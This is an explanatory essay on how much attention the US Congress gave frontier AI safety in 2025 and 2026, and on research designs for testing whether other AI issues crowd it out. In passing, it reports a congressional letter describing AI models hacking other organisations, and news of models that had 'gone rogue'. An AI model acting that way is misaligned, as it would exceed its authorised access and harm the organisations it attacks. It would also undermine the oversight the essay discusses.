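In January 2026 Axios called the debate over frontier regulation "largely drowned out". That is a fair description of 2025, when few members of Congress said much about very advanced AI. *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) used AI models to search for and score every member's public statements, and found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 of them. Its author calls the results noisy.

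That description was soon out of date. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an "unprecedented expansion" of federal oversight of frontier AI that month. The administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, used export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, and asked OpenAI to restrict another. The July security incidents came later, so they can't have caused this expansion.

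The incidents added to the pressure. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) asked the Speaker for immediate hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Their letter begins with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacking other organisations, warns of "a much larger catastrophe", and then turns to unemployment. The signatories evidently treated the two issues as complements, expecting job losses to strengthen the case for hearings on safety.

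After the November elections, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) mentioned models that had "gone rogue" in its opening lines. A day earlier, Broadband Breakfast had reported that Representative Greg Landsman was planning one large bill for the new Congress on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. If rogue models and data centres compete for committee time, they will probably do so in 2027.

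Attention to frontier safety has so far recovered even though the other issues are still on the agenda. This counts against a strong version of crowding out, in which a full agenda keeps catastrophic risk off it. A weaker version may still be true, because Congress might have done more about frontier AI if it had had fewer other issues to deal with. The recovery also fits Axios's explanation, which was White House policy. The subject came back when the White House changed its approach, although chip and data-centre companies were lobbying as hard as before.

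### Data that could separate the explanations

An incident or an election can draw attention to several AI issues at once, or bring in legislators who care about different ones. To isolate displacement, a researcher needs an event that makes one issue more urgent but has no direct bearing on frontier safety. A court ruling on AI and copyright is a good candidate because a judge chooses its date. If copyright displaces catastrophic risk, attention to catastrophic risk should fall after such rulings. It should rise if attention to one issue increases attention to the other, and stay about the same if only common causes connect the two.

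Comparing committees would help isolate the effect of a copyright ruling. Suppose the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright, and the Homeland Security Committee, which doesn't, each hold six days of hearings on catastrophic risk in the half-year before the ruling. In the next half-year, Judiciary holds three days and Homeland Security five. If Homeland Security's one-day drop is an estimate of how much Judiciary's total would have fallen without the ruling, then the ruling reduced Judiciary's total by about two days. The researcher would also have to check that Judiciary hadn't passed its safety hearings to another committee.

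Few events offer a clean test of whether one AI issue displaces another, because other political events usually overlap with them. The first big American rulings on training with copyrighted books came in June 2025, during the moratorium fight. The Megaspeed scandal put chip smuggling in the news on 29 October 2026, five days before the elections. There are also few hearings to study. The 102 witnesses in 2025 imply only about 25 AI hearings on all subjects combined, assuming about four witnesses per hearing.

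Documents could settle whether one issue displaced another in a particular case, which statistics can't do. A committee calendar might show that a chair dropped a planned hearing on frontier AI to make room for one on copyright, or a negotiator's notes might show that an audit requirement was traded for a training-data clause. The closest case so far is the British plan to put AI safety and copyright into one bill, but even there the order of events is consistent with other explanations.

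Congressional transcripts from 2023 to 2026 would be the easiest place to start. Language models can already sort tens of thousands of news articles by type of risk, as Allaham and colleagues showed, and sorting the transcripts would be a much smaller job. It would be better to sort them by question than by hearing title, because sorting by title would put Krishnamoorthi's question about a rogue AI army under trade with China.
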